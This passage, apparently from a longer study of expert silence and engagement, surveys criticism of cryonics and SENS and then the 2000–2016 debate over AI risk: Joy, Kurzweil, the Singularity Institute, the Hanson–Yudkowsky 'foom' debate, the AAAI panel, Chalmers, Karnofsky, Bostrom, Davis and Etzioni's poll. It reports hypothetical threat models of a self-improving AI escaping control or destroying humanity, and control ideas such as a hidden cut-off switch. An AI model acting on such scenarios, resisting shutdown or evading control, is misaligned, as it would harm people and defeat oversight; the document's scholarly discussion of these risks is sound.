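Crowley described the search as a way of collecting "second-order evidence", which Levy calls higher-order evidence. By the end of 2010 he thought cryonics clearly gave a person a better chance than burial, and he later signed up. In *An open letter to scientific critics of cryonics*, he warned the experts that he would use their relative silence to persuade others. This is one documented case of silence making a claim more credible to a listener. It can't show how common the effect is, and Crowley already wanted to live forever before he started looking.

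His inference depended on how often experts rebut bad claims. He reasoned that scientists had written volumes against homeopathy and creationism, so they would have done the same against cryonics if it were nonsense. A reader named Maxine pointed out that homeopathy can kill people who might otherwise get proper treatment, while cryonics mostly costs people money and gives them false hope. Scientists have less reason to write against cryonics, so their silence is weaker evidence in its favor. Another reader, David Gerard, thought it entirely reasonable for a scientist to tell advocates to solve the obvious problems before expecting any attention.

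Crowley answered several such excuses in the open letter. He replied to the complaint that nobody can falsify a promise about "someday" by saying that cryonics would be disproved if scientists learned how the brain stores memory and showed that freezing always destroys it. He accepted that cryonicists bore the burden of proof, but thought that an expert who found their many pages of argument worthless could write a few words explaining why.

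Some readers took up the challenge in the blog's comments. One, an anonymous critic who signed as CP, examined the experiments that cryonicists like to cite, in which scientists at the company 21st Century Medicine vitrified a rabbit's kidney, rewarmed it and transplanted it. CP objected that the samples were tiny and that advocates dwelt on one success. A researcher from the company replied that the work rested on hundreds of experiments, including eight kidneys that had supported life after cooling to −45°C. But he conceded that the success at −130°C was a single case, and that the results were almost no evidence about whole human brains. He also thought that repair would take centuries and that cryonicists tended to underestimate it.

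### Later critics

In December 2010 two students at Roskilde University in Denmark, Evelina Martinenaite and Juliette Tavenier, finished a 57-page critique of cryonics as a third-semester project. They reviewed the damage from freezing and the toxicity of the antifreeze, and concluded that current technology could not preserve a whole human body without severe harm. Crowley's *Martinenaite and Tavenier on cryonics* called it by far the most serious critique ever written. But he thought it missed the main question, because cryonicists accept that the harm is severe and the students didn't discuss whether later technology could repair it.

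Pegg answered that point briefly on BBC radio in July 2011, after Ettinger's death. He called future repair an item of faith and said that neither scientists nor cryonicists can predict the future. He described cryonics as "frankly just premature", which is a more modest and more easily defended position than the "infinitesimally low" odds in his 1982 draft.

Detailed criticism also exposed a weak argument on the advocates' side. Alcor had estimated that a second's worth of chemical change at body temperature takes about 24 million years in liquid nitrogen. The estimate uses the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a reaction is

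k = A e^(−E/RT),

where E is the energy needed to start the reaction, T is the temperature, R is a constant and A reflects how often molecules collide. Alcor used about 29 kilojoules per mole for E, taking a very fast enzyme as its worst case. Doug Clow, who had a chemistry degree, wrote in a guest post on Crowley's blog that 10 would be more reasonable. With that value the reaction slows by a factor of only about 120,000, so a century of storage would do as much damage as seven hours at body temperature.

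Clow still thought the bodies would stay preserved, because molecules locked in a glassy solid can hardly collide, which makes A extremely small. Mazur, a critic of cryonics, had also said that molecules barely move at such temperatures except over geological time. Alcor's conclusion still held, but its calculation did not support it, and someone with a chemistry degree could have shown the flaw years earlier.

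The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks made a more expert attack in MIT Technology Review in September 2015. Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* quotes much of it. Hendricks studies a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a complete map of the connections between them for 30 years but still can't simulate the worm's mind, because the map doesn't show what each connection does. That depends on molecular details, which he said cryonics companies do not preserve. He called revival "an abjectly false hope" and said people who profit from it deserve contempt.

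Advocates objected in Biostasis' *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* that Hendricks had confused cryonics with copying a mind into a computer, when many cryonicists expect doctors to repair the original brain. This is only a partial defence, because if a person's memories are stored in molecular details that preservation destroys, repairing the brain won't restore those memories either.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth gave a better answer in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He agreed that nobody should sell cryonics without evidence that it preserves the brain's wiring. He had founded a prize for showing this, and said that companies had failed for five years to meet its terms. But he argued that scientists can learn how each type of neuron behaves from other experiments, and then infer a good deal about a particular brain from detailed images of its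 structure. He also described a new method that fixes the brain with a chemical before cooling it, and had checked samples himself under an electron microscope.

Hendricks replied in the comments that he and Hayworth agreed about most things. He had no objection to research on preservation, but he objected to selling it, which he compared to selling tickets to Mars in 2015. He then named a point on which they disagreed. When worms learn to avoid a taste, a receptor molecule moves to certain synapses, perhaps without changing anything visible in Hayworth's images. The exchange between the two neuroscientists had begun with contempt, but it led to a disagreement that scientists can test, about whether memories leave visible traces. Surveys on brain preservation in 2025 and 2026 asked experts for their views.

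In *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Merkle recounts asking Hendricks several times for references and finally receiving a link to Hayworth's foundation. He concluded that the simplest explanation for the lack of published refutations is that cryonics, done under reasonable conditions, "actually works". This is a poor inference, because refutations would also be lacking if few scientists cared to study the subject. Merkle was already an advocate, but he was using the silence to persuade others, as Crowley had said he would.

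### A life-extension claim that experts answered

Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist of ageing who trained as a computer scientist, claimed that people could live far longer than anyone has so far if the damage of ageing were regularly repaired. This sounded about as unlikely as cryonics. His plan, called SENS (Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence), sorted the damage into seven types, such as lost cells, mutations and accumulated waste, and proposed a way to repair or neutralize each one. Like the cryonicists, he courted the press, but he also published in journals with established researchers. Biologists could study the damage he described in living animals, so they could judge more of his claim than cryobiologists could of Ettinger's.

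In November 2005, Huber Warner and 27 other specialists replied in the journal EMBO Reports with *Science Fact and the SENS Agenda*. They argued that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had ever extended the life of any organism, and that developing even one could take decades. They also wrote that the plan commanded no respect among informed scientists, which describes their colleagues' opinion but gives no reason to reject the plan. De Grey published a response in the same journal.

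That year Technology Review, with money from a foundation de Grey had helped start, offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". In July 2006 the five judges decided that no entry had done so. The magazine still gave half the money to the geneticist Preston Estep and his co-authors for the best attempt. One judge, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, said he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right, but thought Estep's group had been too quick to call them pseudoscience.

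To win the prize, critics had to show that SENS did not deserve debate, and a plan can deserve debate even if it is very likely to fail. The result was therefore hardly a success for SENS, although its supporters could now say that critics had tried to refute it and failed. Still, anyone thinking of giving money to de Grey in 2006 could read criticisms by named specialists, his replies and the judges' opinions. On cryonics, Crowley had found only a column about strawberries and a school essay four years later.

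Despite the answers, the investor Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to de Grey's foundation two months after the judges reported. The critics also didn't settle the science. Their point that none of the therapies had lengthened any animal's life was fair in 2005, but in 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that removing worn-out "senescent" cells, one of de Grey's seven proposals, had extended the median lifespan of ordinary mice by about a quarter. That result doesn't show that the other six work. Readers could tell which part of the dispute it changed because the critics had said in print what evidence was missing.

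## The AI record, 2000 to 2013

Unlike cryobiologists, who had adopted a rule against cryonicists, AI researchers never adopted one against people who predicted an intelligence explosion. Some spoke at these advocates' conferences, and a panel of leading researchers spent months on the subject. But most of their answers were about how fast the technology would advance, and very few addressed the claim that a capable machine's goals could make it dangerous.

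### Joy's essay and the Stanford symposium

Bill Joy argued in his April 2000 Wired essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that their products might copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or a large factory. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a step he called relinquishment.

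John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid soon answered in an essay. They argued that Joy's forecast left out society, including the governments, markets and protesters that also shape technologies. Public opposition, for example, had already slowed the spread of genetically modified food.

Joy defended his case at a free public symposium that Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford on 1 April 2000. The announcement, which the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000), lists the university's computer science and philosophy departments among the sponsors. It describes recent books by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as "not the works of crackpots", though it calls their scenarios "science-fiction-like". *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (The Integrity Papers, 2000), an attendee's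 account, puts the audience at 700 to 800.

Moravec gave Joy a reasoned answer, recorded in the partial transcript *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He said that societies develop defences against new weapons, much as bodies evolved immune systems, and that if somebody engineered a disease, a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it. He also compared the new technologies to dynamite, which in a sense reproduces itself because books spread the knowledge of how to make it. But somebody still has to read the book and make the dynamite, so the comparison doesn't cover the things Joy feared, which spread without further human help, perhaps before anyone has a defence.

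Kurzweil answered by reading out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up developing software and hardware because of the harm they might do, and the audience laughed. Less than half an hour later, according to the same attendee, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything without restraint would be naive.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, doubted the forecasts of machine intelligence. He thought people understood intelligence too poorly to build it soon, and compared the problem to fusion power, which had absorbed decades of spending without a good enough theory. Nobody on the stage denied that a machine could think, because Hofstadter had deliberately not invited anyone who did. He told the attendee afterwards that he had heard nothing new.

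Hofstadter still thought the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's account of a later conference. But he left the subject out of his 2007 book. He told *American Scientist* that the singularity "sort of disgusts" him and that he didn't want to deal with science-fiction scenarios. He also said that Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with rubbish so closely that the two were very hard to separate.

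Other people noticed the same reluctance. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wondered what Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett thought of such forecasts, and guessed that speculating about them was "beneath their dignity". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who had been Hofstadter's doctoral student, wrote in a 2019 book that she had read Kurzweil's books and found them largely ridiculous. Her reason was that software doesn't improve as fast as hardware. Distaste and the effort of sorting good ideas from bad therefore explain some of the silence, which is consistent with experts staying quiet for reasons unrelated to a claim's merits. But at least one expert who stayed quiet, Mitchell, also thought she had found a flaw.

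### Answers to Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, drew the most replies. Its central idea is a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology improves exponentially. The critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes this law as an attempt to prove the singularity inevitable. In Chalmers's summary, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, and Burden and colleagues note that he dated the singularity to 2045. Kurzweil was an optimist who expected people to merge with their machines, so a critic could refute his dates without addressing the argument that AI could be dangerous.

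Specialists did try to refute Kurzweil's claims. Lanier had already objected, in response to Kurzweil's earlier work, that software grows slower and more bloated as chips get faster, and Kurzweil had answered him in *One Half of an Argument*. Hofstadter published a paper in 2005 doubting that anyone could forecast AI by extrapolating hardware. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, reviewed Kurzweil's argument in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006, so the field's literature did address it. In the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he shared Kurzweil's ethics but not his technological optimism. He was willing to "salute our new overlords" if witty, original machines made humans obsolete, which shows that some of these critics were not debating the danger of AI.

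Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000, and it ran annual Singularity Summits from 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Peter Norvig, Rodney Brooks and Sebastian Thrun, all leading figures in AI or robotics, among the speakers. But experts who spoke at the summits did not necessarily respond to the institute's claims. In 2006 Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, mostly described his self-driving car and said little about the singularity.

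Norvig engaged more directly the next year. According to Reason (2007), he pointed out that global output had grown by a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and that neither output nor life expectancy showed any sign of accelerating. Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology. He added that output figures miss improvements in quality, citing a basic Apple computer that cost $2,275 in 1977 and a far better one that cost $1,149 thirty years later. His first answer defended the law by limiting it to information technology. The audience could see that he then needed a separate argument that intelligence would improve the way chips do.

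At least one AI researcher considered the danger possible. In *What about the Singularity?*, a short essay on a personal web page, Benjamin Kuipers (2006) imagined leaving a self-improving machine alone for a weekend. It might destroy humanity on purpose, or by accident "while learning something else". He wrote that people in 2050 would perhaps laugh at this, as they laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but he added, "But perhaps not."

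In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted a special issue to the singularity. Vernor Vinge defended the idea, and the economist Robin Hanson explored what it might do to growth. Brooks argued that machines would become intelligent gradually rather than at a single moment. Richard Jones, the critic of Drexler, attacked the nanotechnology that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on. The editors also collected short opinions from famous technologists. Gordon Moore, whose observation about computer chips had inspired many of the forecasts, said only that he was a sceptic and didn't expect it to happen for a long time.

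### The Singularity Institute's papers and the debate with Hanson

The institute's own argument was harder to find and to define precisely. The institute began with the aim of building safe advanced AI, and Yudkowsky set out a design philosophy in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a book-length document on its website. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. Burden and colleagues point out that he didn't specify how much agreement this requires.

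A critic would have had trouble keeping up with the changing positions of Yudkowsky and the institute. Yudkowsky came to regard most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, so a critic who spent months rebutting *Creating Friendly AI* would have refuted a text Yudkowsky no longer defended. The institute also moved from trying to build advanced AI to worrying about its safety, and Burden and colleagues could not establish when. Yudkowsky's main statement of the danger had no academic publisher until 2008, when Oxford University Press included it as a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Steve Omohundro's paper on AI drives appeared in the proceedings of a small conference for people who already took human-level AI seriously.

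The advocates are responsible for much of the lack of answers in the first half of the period. They published few technical papers, put most of their writing on their own sites and kept changing the claim. By 2009 AI researchers had less excuse for not answering, because they could read both the Oxford chapter and Omohundro in an afternoon.

The longest reply came from outside AI research. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, a process they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought one project might get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson answered that the great accelerations of the past, such as farming and industry, had drawn on innovations from many places, and he expected AI to develop in the same way. They debated again in person in 2011. The collected debate runs to more than 700 pages.

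Hanson had worked in AI before he became an economist, and he responded to the claim as Yudkowsky stated it. Neither persuaded the other, but Yudkowsky improved his contribution in a 2013 technical report by reframing the matter as a question about returns: how much more ability does a machine gain when it uses its extra ability to improve itself? People could collect evidence on that question. Most of the audience, though, already followed the blog.

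### The AAAI panel

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden and Thrun. Kurzweil, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom are not on the list.

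The panel's members split into three groups. One considered the pace of AI and fears of losing control of it, another looked at near-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and the third considered ethics and law. After several months of email and telephone calls, they met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the result in a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*.

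The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control, but it favoured more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and expected technical work to show how likely each version of it was. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

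But Horvitz and Selman did not give that rationale. The closest they came was to remark that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which is relevant to when powerful machines will arrive but not to whether people could control them. They traced the fear of losing control to popular novels and films about robots. They didn't mention Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on robots rebelling. The members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so they may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down. The report also has no count of opinions, so an outsider couldn't tell whether two members dissented or ten. The first large survey to ask AI researchers individually, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, began only in 2012.

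The attempt to reassure people started badly when The New York Times reported on the meeting in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted the text, still in its interim version, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in an academic book, with a commentary. The panel did have one lasting effect. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz traces the long-running programme of expert reports of that name back to the panel. But the panel gave neither the public nor the advocates an argument they could examine.

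### Chalmers and his commentators

David Chalmers wanted to make sceptics of the intelligence explosion say which premise of the argument for it they rejected. He had debated the idea on Australian television in 1996, with Brooks and the AI researcher Doug Lenat, and he developed his 2010 paper from a talk at the 2009 Summit. He blamed "academic resistance" on the idea's speculative flavour. Replies to the paper filled two special issues of the Journal of Consciousness Studies, according to Awret's introduction to them.

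In his response, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries. About four firmly expected a singularity, and another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and seven wholeheartedly so. He judged that only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail: those by McDermott, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Chalmers was judging replies to his own paper, so his count deserves some caution, but he gave reasons for each judgment. For example, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn objected that intelligence is more than information-processing, and he replied that his argument never assumed otherwise.

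McDermott's reply shows what the numbered premises made possible. He objected that a series of improvements can go on for ever and still stop short of a limit. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total never passes 20. Chalmers answered that he had defined the steps so that each gain is at least some fixed amount δ. After n steps the total gain is then at least nδ, which has no limit. The definition answers McDermott's formal point, but it moves the burden to the premise that every machine can build a successor better by at least δ, which one can still doubt. (The journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper by mistake, so this may not be the objection at its best.)

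McDermott also argued from the difficulty of certain computing problems. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, wrote a rebuttal with his colleague Anna Salamon. He reported that McDermott agreed with it, a rare outcome between critics and advocates of speculative technology.

Two commentators argued that people shouldn't spend much time on the singularity. McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more urgent, and Dennett was more worried about dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, and that millions of others could still work on environmental problems.

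The symposium was not representative of AI researchers. Chalmers classed six of the eight who contributed as favouring the idea or leaning towards it, and only McDermott and Igor Aleksander as sceptics. In 2009, about three years before the commentaries appeared, the AAAI panel had leaned heavily towards scepticism. Presumably the people who agreed to write about the singularity were those who already found it interesting. The journal also specialised in consciousness, so most AI researchers would not have seen the exchange. Still, academics could now publish on the subject, and in 2012 Springer brought out *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly volume edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues that collected arguments on both sides.

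### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the most searching criticism of the Singularity Institute because donors kept asking him about it. In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which he posted in May 2012 on LessWrong, a forum popular with its supporters, he advised against giving it money. He had three main objections to its case:

- An immensely powerful AI would be very dangerous even if its designers believed they had given it a safe goal, because they might have made a mistake. The institute's own plan could therefore make things worse.
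- The institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, but does nothing to make anyone drive it. A very capable AI might work the same way.
- The feared scenario required many separate assumptions to hold together, so it was much less likely than it sounded.

He also complained that the institute had few accomplishments, few endorsements from impressive people and little interest in testing its ideas against outside opinion.

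Yudkowsky replied to the second objection in June. He argued that a program that recommends plans still has to search for plans that score well by some standard. If a plan is too complicated for people to check, people's safety depends on whether that standard was right, and the original problem returns. In July, Muehlhauser replied to the criticism of the organisation. He accepted much of it and listed improvements, some of which had begun before Karnofsky wrote.

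The institute gave up the Summits, took its present name and put more of its effort into mathematical research. It's hard to know how much of this was due to Karnofsky. LessWrong readers mostly disagreed with him but made his essay one of the forum's highest-rated posts, so these advocates did want detailed criticism. Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety, and in 2016 he said he had come to take the risk much more seriously.

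### The replies by form

The prominent critical replies of the period come to 26, if each sceptical commentator on Chalmers counts separately.

| Form of response | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No count possible | Thrun's 2006 talk is one visible case |
| Brief dismissal | 3 | Kurzweil's spoof of Joy, Rees, Moore |
| Exclusion | 0 | |
| Straw man | 3 | Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn |
| Partial engagement | 9 | Moravec, Holland, Norvig, the AAAI panel, Pigliucci, Aleksander, Dennett, Hanson and Jesse Prinz on Chalmers |
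| Detailed rebuttal | 11 | Brown and Duguid, Lanier, Hofstadter, McDermott (twice), Aaronson, Brooks, Hanson on Yudkowsky, Bringsjord, Plotnitsky, Karnofsky |

The AAAI panel falls in the middle because its members studied the claim and recommended research on it, but published their verdict without the reasons for it. Some placements are debatable, and a search of old conference proceedings would probably turn up more replies. The table can't show what share of AI researchers ever answered, which must have been tiny.

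Even so, eleven detailed rebuttals in thirteen years is far more than cryonics received. Five disputed Kurzweil's or Moravec's forecasts of fast progress, four disputed the intelligence explosion, and one answered Joy. Only the rebuttal by Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, addressed the claim that a powerful machine would be dangerous because of the goals people gave it. An AI researcher who wanted to know in 2012 what colleagues thought was wrong with Omohundro's argument could read that the AAAI panel was not worried, but could not find the panel's reasons.

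## The AI record from 2014

In 2014 the claim that a machine's goals could make it dangerous reached the newspapers, and reporters began asking AI researchers what they thought of it.

### Warnings from famous people

In spring 2014, four scientists used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn about AI in the British newspaper The Independent. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was preparing for it, and argued that people would do more to prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, but Stuart Russell of Berkeley had co-written the standard AI textbook.

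Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. It combined the intelligence explosion, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in one argument, which gave critics a single text to answer. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?* (2016) quotes Hawking telling the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In December 2014 the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the subject.

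Apart from Russell, none of these people was an AI researcher, which let several critics question their credentials instead of addressing their argument.

### Evil robots and crowded planets

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had spoken at the Singularity Summits, told everyone to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Brooks, 2014). He blamed the alarm on well-known people "who are in tech but not AI". He argued that a program that learns to pick out cats in videos doesn't know what a cat is, and that the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company, can't tell a person from any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would need intentions, a deep understanding of people and hands more dexterous than theirs, which he thought would most likely take centuries.

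Brooks also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else. He concluded that everybody was guessing. But that gives as much reason to doubt a prediction of "centuries" as one of "soon", and Brooks had called the time scale a completely open question just before citing the study.

His essay makes a reasoned case about timing but also attacks a straw man. He called worry about AI that is "intentionally evil" pure fearmongering, although neither Omohundro nor Bostrom had relied on evil intentions, and Bostrom's paperclip machine destroys people because they are in the way.

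Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel and then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark of the period. Early in 2015 a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* asked him about the warnings, and Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but nobody could work on it productively now. He argued that human-level AI would need quite different methods, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. When the reporter asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he talked about those methods and didn't say yes or no.

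Ng repeated the comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that people hadn't landed on Mars yet. At a machine learning conference that December, he used overcrowding on Alpha Centauri as his example instead, according to an organiser's account for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. He was speaking at a symposium that also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and LeCun of Facebook, so he was not avoiding the subject. But people remember the joke, which is only an argument for waiting. Waiting would make sense if people could be sure of plenty of warning and if the preparations would not take long.

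Brooks returned to the subject several times. In a 2015 essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, he warned that "think" and "intelligence" each have many meanings. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of "hysteria". By then he described the claim more accurately. A passage reproduced in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) refers to AI "that has values different from ours" and does not mention evil. Brooks listed such AI among things that were not going to happen, and attributed the fear of it to common forecasting errors.

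### Davis's review

In October 2014 an AI researcher finally answered the argument about goals. Ernest Davis of New York University reviewed *Superintelligence* in five pages. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, praised its opening chapters as the best survey of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence he had seen, and then attacked four assumptions in the rest:

- Intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing. Davis thought Bostrom's forecast of a fast takeoff depended heavily on this simplification. Running a program ten times faster, he wrote, only saves time.
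- More intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice and don't rule over them.
- A superintelligence could do almost anything, including outwitting eight billion people who objected.
- Building intelligence is fairly easy, while giving a machine ethics is very hard.

Davis was most original on the last point. He argued that an AI that could manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, so he found it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine not to do anything they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people because the machine might manipulate the preferences of living ones. He also wanted each robot to have an internal cut-off switch that it could neither find nor block.

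Four months later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied point by point. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) argued that Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom had labelled his equations "for illustration only" and had never called an AI omnipotent. On speed, the reply calculated that a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person gets through about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, so "only" saving time could be a huge advantage. It conceded that a scientist who has to wait for somebody to build a particle accelerator gains much less. On ethics, it answered that someone can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them.

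Readers disagreed about whether Davis had been fair. In *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a reader with little connection to either institute found no significant misrepresentation. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote that many accounts had distorted the book. Davis did guess, from the book's tone alone, that Bostrom put the chance of disaster at one half or more.

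But Davis named the steps he rejected and said why, which the AAAI panel's report had not done. MIRI called his review one of the more substantive critiques it had seen. He also conceded more than Brooks or Ng. He agreed that a general AI could be dangerous and did not object to rules that would halt research far short of human intelligence, although he didn't expect anyone to need them in the foreseeable future.

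### A letter that nearly everyone could sign

On 11 January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which asked for more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees had co-founded to study existential risk, reported over 70 initial signatories, and thousands more people signed later.

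The signatories included people who might be pictured in opposing camps. Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three researchers most associated with deep learning. Other signatories were Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Rees, who had once placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the fringe.

They could all sign because the letter is vague about the danger. It refers to "potential pitfalls" and mentions neither extinction nor an intelligence explosion, so a signature shows only that someone favoured the research. Still, younger researchers could see from it that respected people in their field considered such work worthwhile. Four days later Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and several universities published "Concrete Problems in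 AI Safety", which turned some of the worries into experiments on ordinary learning systems.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought the apparent dispute was mostly an illusion. He collected statements by prominent researchers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, and Krakovna (2015) summarised the result in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Sceptics and believers both said that nobody should panic or ban AI research, and that a few bright people should start on the problem. The sceptics put the first point first, and the believers the second. Alexander had looked only at researchers with strong public statements, so his list doesn't show what the silent majority thought. It also leaves out the size of the disagreement, since someone who thinks the problem deserves "a couple of bright people" and someone who thinks it could kill everyone agree on little beyond the next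 step.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had also signed the letter. In September 2016 he published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He objected to Bostrom's use of surveys of AI researchers and ran his own survey of fellows of AAAI, the field's main American society.

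Etzioni's poll asked only when we will achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 people who answered, 41 percent of those he asked.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that rule, 92.5 percent of the respondents were unworried.

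One of them was Stuart Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They objected that Etzioni had claimed in his subtitle that few experts believed in a threat, when he had only asked them about dates. They pointed out that he could have added up the same answers differently and reported that 75 percent of experts consider superintelligence inevitable.

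Forecasts of a distant breakthrough also did not contradict Bostrom, who had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent one. Bostrom's own survey had asked about consequences, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or worse. That figure is also flawed, because it combines ordinary bad outcomes with catastrophe, but it at least comes from a question about harm.

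They also responded to Etzioni's other argument, that people who talk about doom forget the benefits of AI. They replied that engineers who study meltdowns aren't forgetting that nuclear power makes electricity.

In a short, gracious reply dated 2 November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that scientists should judge claims about risk by data, which his article had supplied. He did not explain how a question about dates could measure belief in a danger. A reader who saw only the original headline would have been misled about what the poll asked.

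Etzioni's considered opinion was milder than the headline. He told the magazine Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 to 100 years. Some years later he proposed warning signs that human-level AI was getting close, which are summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that can pass limited language tests such as Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. These signs were an improvement on the poll because anyone can check whether they have appeared. Language models have since mastered the Winograd schemas.

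### The coffee robot

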